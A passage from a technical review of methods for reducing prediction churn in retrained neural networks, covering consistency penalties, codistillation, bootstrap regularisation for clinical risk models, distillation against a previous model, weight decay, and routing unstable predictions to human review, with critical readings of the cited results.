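| BBB-Martins | 0.6% | −89% | −85% |
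| BBBP | 1.4% | −78% | −68% |
| AMES | 6.9% | −38% | −14% |

The median reduction relative to two-network bagging is 45%. The increase on DILI is within the margin of error, which is large because that test set has only 76 molecules.

All these models learned from one fixed pool, so the doubt about the bagging results applies here too. That doubt matters less when comparing this method with two-network bagging, because both use about 86% of the pool's distinct molecules. The penalty seems to help beyond two-network bagging, but its effect across fresh samples could be larger or smaller.

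Shortlists also became more stable. On Pgp, the overlap between the ten most promising molecules from each of two retrained models rose from 0.24 to 0.63, whereas bagging five networks had left it unchanged.

Symmetric KL fell by 98 to 99% on every data set, far more than churn did. On DILI it fell to about 0.01 nats, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.07 between two probabilities near 0.5. Labels still changed on 14% of molecules, which could happen with such small gaps only if many predictions were close to the decision boundary. The penalty therefore probably makes the networks less confident as well as more consistent.

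#### The cost in accuracy

Twin-bootstrap lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across the nine data sets. Accuracy fell by 7.1 points on MOF-thermal and, on average, barely changed across the other eight. Prastalo and Jablonka describe the change on AMES as within the margin of error, but the figures from their later tuning experiment imply a loss of about 2.4 points on that data set.

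They chose λ on BACE alone, trying 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 and taking the largest value that kept accuracy within two points of a single network's. This gave 300, which they then used for the other eight data sets. But 300 was the largest value they tried, and accuracy on BACE was still 1.2 points above the single network's, so the accuracy limit did not affect the choice.

Tuning λ separately for MOF-thermal gave values averaging about 15. Accuracy then matched the single network's, but the penalty reduced churn by 9.2 points instead of 14.1. Five-network bagging had reduced churn by 10.5 points on the same data, so the penalty's advantage over bagging there depended on a loss of accuracy.

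The value of 300 failed badly on pre-trained networks. Accuracy fell from 87.6% to 61.8% on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs. ChemBERTa, a language model pre-trained on molecules written as text, lost 11 to 18 points on six chemistry data sets, and its churn rose sharply on three of them. Churn almost vanished on BBBP because the model gave every molecule the more common label.

Applying the rule again for each kind of network selected λ = 10. Churn on Waterbirds then fell by 55%, with accuracy at 87.2%, and ChemBERTa's churn fell by 9 to 76%. The results for a network that reads BACE molecules as graphs show how the balance changes with λ:

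| λ | Accuracy | Churn | Symmetric KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 74.2% | 23.0% | 0.486 |
| 1 | 78.1% | 13.3% | 0.144 |
| 3 | 76.9% | 10.6% | 0.091 |
| 10 | 74.7% | 11.1% | 0.058 |
| 30 | 70.6% | 16.1% | 0.028 |
| 100 | 61.3% | 16.4% | 0.007 |
| 300 | 58.2% | 7.1% | 0.004 |

The predicted probabilities get steadily closer together as λ grows, but churn falls, rises and falls again. A strong penalty probably pushes most predictions towards 0.5, where a tiny difference can change the label. The rule selects λ = 10, which gives lower accuracy and higher churn than λ = 3. A developer should look at the whole curve rather than take the largest λ that a tolerance allows.

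### How much data the two networks should share

Consistency penalties are older than twin-bootstrap. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018), in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, trained two networks at once and gave each a loss term for matching the other's predictions. They called this method *codistillation* and used it mainly to speed up training. On a language-modelling task, two codistilled networks reached a single network's best error in half as many steps. Most of this benefit disappeared when both networks trained on the same text instead of different random parts of it, so each network was evidently learning about the other's data through its predictions.

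Anil and colleagues measured stability in a different experiment, using networks that predict clicks on advertisements. Codistillation reduced the average difference between two retrainings' predicted probabilities from 0.029 to 0.019, while averaging two networks reduced it to 0.022. Only one of the codistilled networks is needed after training, so making predictions takes no more computation than with a single ordinary network. But they retrained on the same data set, so they did not directly measure how much predictions change with a new sample.

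Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, gave both networks all the training data and used symmetric KL as the penalty. They then kept one network from each pair and compared it with networks from other training runs:

| Image collection | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy with penalty | Churn, ordinary training | Churn with penalty |
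| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 94.6% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 76.6% | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 76.7% | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 61.0% | 61.6% | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.2% | 89.6% | 14.3% | 8.5% |

Accuracy rose on all five datasets, so reducing churn does not always reduce accuracy. The figures may slightly overstate the improvement, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that gave the lowest churn on each dataset. They also kept the training data fixed, so they measured only churn between seeds.

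Prastalo and Jablonka tested all three degrees of sharing against changes in the bootstrap sample, on eleven data sets:

| Data that the two networks share | Average change in churn (points) | Data sets that lost over 5 points of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −10.1 | 2 |
| About 40% (twin-bootstrap) | −7.7 | 1 |
| All | −5.3 | 1 |

They recommend 40% because using separate data reduced accuracy too much on two data sets, while full sharing increased churn on one. The evidence for this is weak, because the increase was 0.4 points on DILI, well within the margin of error, and twin-bootstrap also lost a lot of accuracy on MOF-thermal.

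The fixed pool may also explain the order of the results. If the networks with no shared data split the whole pool between them, each pair learns from 100% of it. A twin-bootstrap pair learns from about 86%, and a pair that shares one bootstrap sample learns from about 63%. Retrained pairs should be more alike when each pair uses more of the pool, even if the penalty is no better.

Full sharing is therefore the most informative condition, because its pairs use no more of the pool than a single network does. Churn still fell by 5.3 points, so the penalty itself probably reduces dependence on the sample. But churn could also have fallen partly because some models stopped distinguishing between molecules. On HIA, one of the eleven data sets, an ordinary network is only three or four points more accurate than always predicting the most common class, so a model that always predicted that class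 would not have lost enough accuracy to appear in the last column.

### A penalty for clinical risk models

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, wanted a single stable model instead of an ensemble. Their method first trains 200 networks on bootstrap samples. It then trains a final network on the full training set, with a penalty on the distance between its predictions and those of the 200. For N patients, the penalty is

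(λ/N) Σᵢ average over b of |log f_b(xᵢ) − log f(xᵢ)|

where f is the final network and f_b is a bootstrap network. Each training step uses a random 100 of the 200.

They tried this on simulated data and three medical data sets. GUSTO-I records deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, Framingham records heart disease, and SUPPORT follows seriously ill hospital patients. The table shows the average distance between a model's predictions and the median of the bootstrap networks' predictions, and the share of predictions that were unusually far from that median:

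| Data set | People | Distance, ordinary network | Distance with penalty | Unusual, ordinary network | Unusual with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | 4,000 | 0.048 | 0.034 | 6% | 4% |
| GUSTO-I | 40,830 | 0.059 | 0.019 | 87% | 14% |
| Framingham | 4,434 | 0.088 | 0.057 | 55% | 21% |
| SUPPORT | 9,103 | 0.092 | 0.071 | 58% | 40% |

The models' ability to rank patients by risk was about the same with and without the penalty.

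However, the distance to the bootstrap median is almost exactly what the penalty minimises, because the median is the value with the smallest average absolute distance to a set of numbers. A lower distance shows that the training worked as intended, but it does not show that two models trained this way on separate samples would agree. Testing that would require repeating the whole procedure on new samples and comparing the final networks.

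The ordinary network on GUSTO-I is also a strange baseline. It should resemble one more bootstrap network, so about 5% of its predictions should be unusual on average, but 87% are. Its average distance of 0.059 is nearly as large as the average risk of death in the data, 0.07. A systematic difference in training, or an unlucky run, may therefore explain much of the improvement.

An average of all 200 networks was even closer to the median. Matijevic and Yau prefer the single model because it is easier to interpret. In the Framingham data, for example, some bootstrap networks rank blood pressure among the most important measurements and others rank it near the bottom. But the importance scores they use, called Shapley values, can be averaged to give the ensemble one set of explanations. A single network does not show the disagreement, and they did not test whether its explanations would stay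 similar with a new sample. Its clearest advantage is that it makes predictions faster than the ensemble, but training it still requires the 200 bootstrap networks.

### Agreeing with the previous model

To limit how many answers change when a new model replaces a deployed one, a company can use *distillation*, which trains the new model partly on the old one's predictions. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, replace each training label with

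a × (true label) + (1 − a) × (old model's prediction)

where a is between 0 and 1. For cross-entropy, the best prediction is the average of these targets. If p is the true probability at an input and g is the old model's prediction, the new model therefore approaches

ap + (1 − a)g

given enough data and a flexible enough network. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove that some choice of a also gives the lowest possible loss under a fixed limit on KL divergence from the old model. Developers can thus control churn through the training labels and avoid a harder optimisation problem.

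The formula also implies that the new model keeps a fixed share of the old model's error, (1 − a)(g − p), however much new data there is. If a patient's true risk is 14%, the old model gives 6%, and a = 0.4, the new model's prediction approaches 9.2% as new data is added. The patient then stays below a 10% treatment threshold because of the sample used to train the old model.

A simplified calculation separates agreement with a predecessor from independence of the sample. Suppose two hospitals each have an old model and new data, all from independent samples. Let V be the variance of each old model's prediction, and also of a prediction from the new data alone. If distillation simply mixes the two predictions, the expected squared disagreements are:

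| Weight on the new labels, a | With the hospital's own old model | Between the two hospitals' new models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2V | 2V |
| 0.5 | 0.5V | V |
| 0.1 | 0.02V | 1.64V |
| 0 | 0 | 2V |

At a = 0.5, distillation halves the disagreement between hospitals, because each new model combines two samples. At a = 0.1, each hospital's new model is almost the same as its old one, but the two hospitals disagree nearly as much as they would without distillation. The benefit would be smaller if the new training set included the old one.

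Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues had earlier proposed a more selective method, the *anchor loss*, in *Launch and Iterate* (2016). It uses the old model's prediction only where the old model's label was correct, and otherwise uses a rescaled true label. This can distort probabilities. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 60% and the old model predicts exactly that. An anchor loss that averages the old prediction equally with the true label on correct cases, and uses the full label on the others, leads to a new prediction of 48%, whereas distillation would keep it at 60%. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues also found that distillation worked considerably better in experiments.

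They tested methods designed to make repeated training runs agree, including codistillation, and found them ineffective at reducing churn against an old model. Conversely, low churn against an old model is weak evidence that a training procedure is stable. Distillation can also reduce churn only up to a point before it limits the new model's performance, according to *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023). That paper focuses on *negative flips*, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, because these disrupt users most.

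### Weight penalties and more data

A penalty on large weights lowers variance in linear models, but the evidence for networks is mixed. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Prastalo and Jablonka varied its strength from 0.00001 to 0.1 on three data sets and found no detectable effect on churn.

The weight decay settings may have been too weak. In the version used, each training step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the step size times the decay setting. With a step size of 0.001, the strongest setting removes 0.01% per step, or about 5% over the roughly 480 steps of training on BACE. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an effect from a much stronger penalty.

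Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that adding weight decay lowered churn between seeds from 8.4% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.2% to 26.8% on CIFAR-100. Error rates fell by nearly as much, from 8.4% to 6.0% and from 31.4% to 26.7%, so the networks may have agreed more mainly because they were right more often.

More data usually improves both accuracy and stability, but the amount needed varies greatly. Pate and colleagues' risk models, with 13 coefficients, became about three times as stable with ten times the data. For the BACE networks, the fitted trend implies that it would take over 40 times as many molecules to reduce symmetric KL as much as bagging two networks does. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, but it explains why a laboratory with 1,000 expensive results would look for another method.

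### Finding unstable predictions with one more retraining

A developer can also leave the deployed model alone and send its least stable predictions to a person. Prastalo and Jablonka's results suggest this procedure:

1. Draw a new bootstrap sample from the training data.
2. Repeat the whole training procedure on it, with a new seed.
3. Run both models on the cases that need a decision.
4. Rank the cases by how much the models disagree.
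5. Have a person review the top 30%.

On the nine chemistry data sets, ranking cases by one pair of networks identified 48 to 83% of label changes, compared with 30% for choosing cases at random.

Two networks' labels either match or differ, so comparing them cannot rank every molecule. On these data sets, the molecules on which the networks disagree usually fill only part of the review list. The gap between the two predicted probabilities is a sensible way to order the rest, although the 48 to 83% figure comes from comparing labels only.

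Reviewing the cases where the deployed model is least certain would avoid the retraining, but Prastalo and Jablonka found that it worked less well than reviewing those with the highest churn. The 10% of molecules with the highest churn accounted for 25 to 60% of label changes, compared with 21 to 47% for the 10% with the most uncertain predictions.

That comparison probably favours churn unfairly. With ten networks, at most 25 of the 45 pairs can disagree on a molecule. Overall churn on MOF-thermal is 21.8%, so no ranking could put more than 25.5% of the changes into the top 10% of molecules. The reported figure for churn is 24.6%, so close to the maximum that the same ten networks were probably used both to rank the molecules and to count the changes. A developer with some labelled cases and a few spare training runs could make a fairer comparison by ranking with one pair of models and counting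 label changes among the others.

A reviewer who also checks a random selection of the remaining 70% might notice mistakes that every retrained model makes with confidence.
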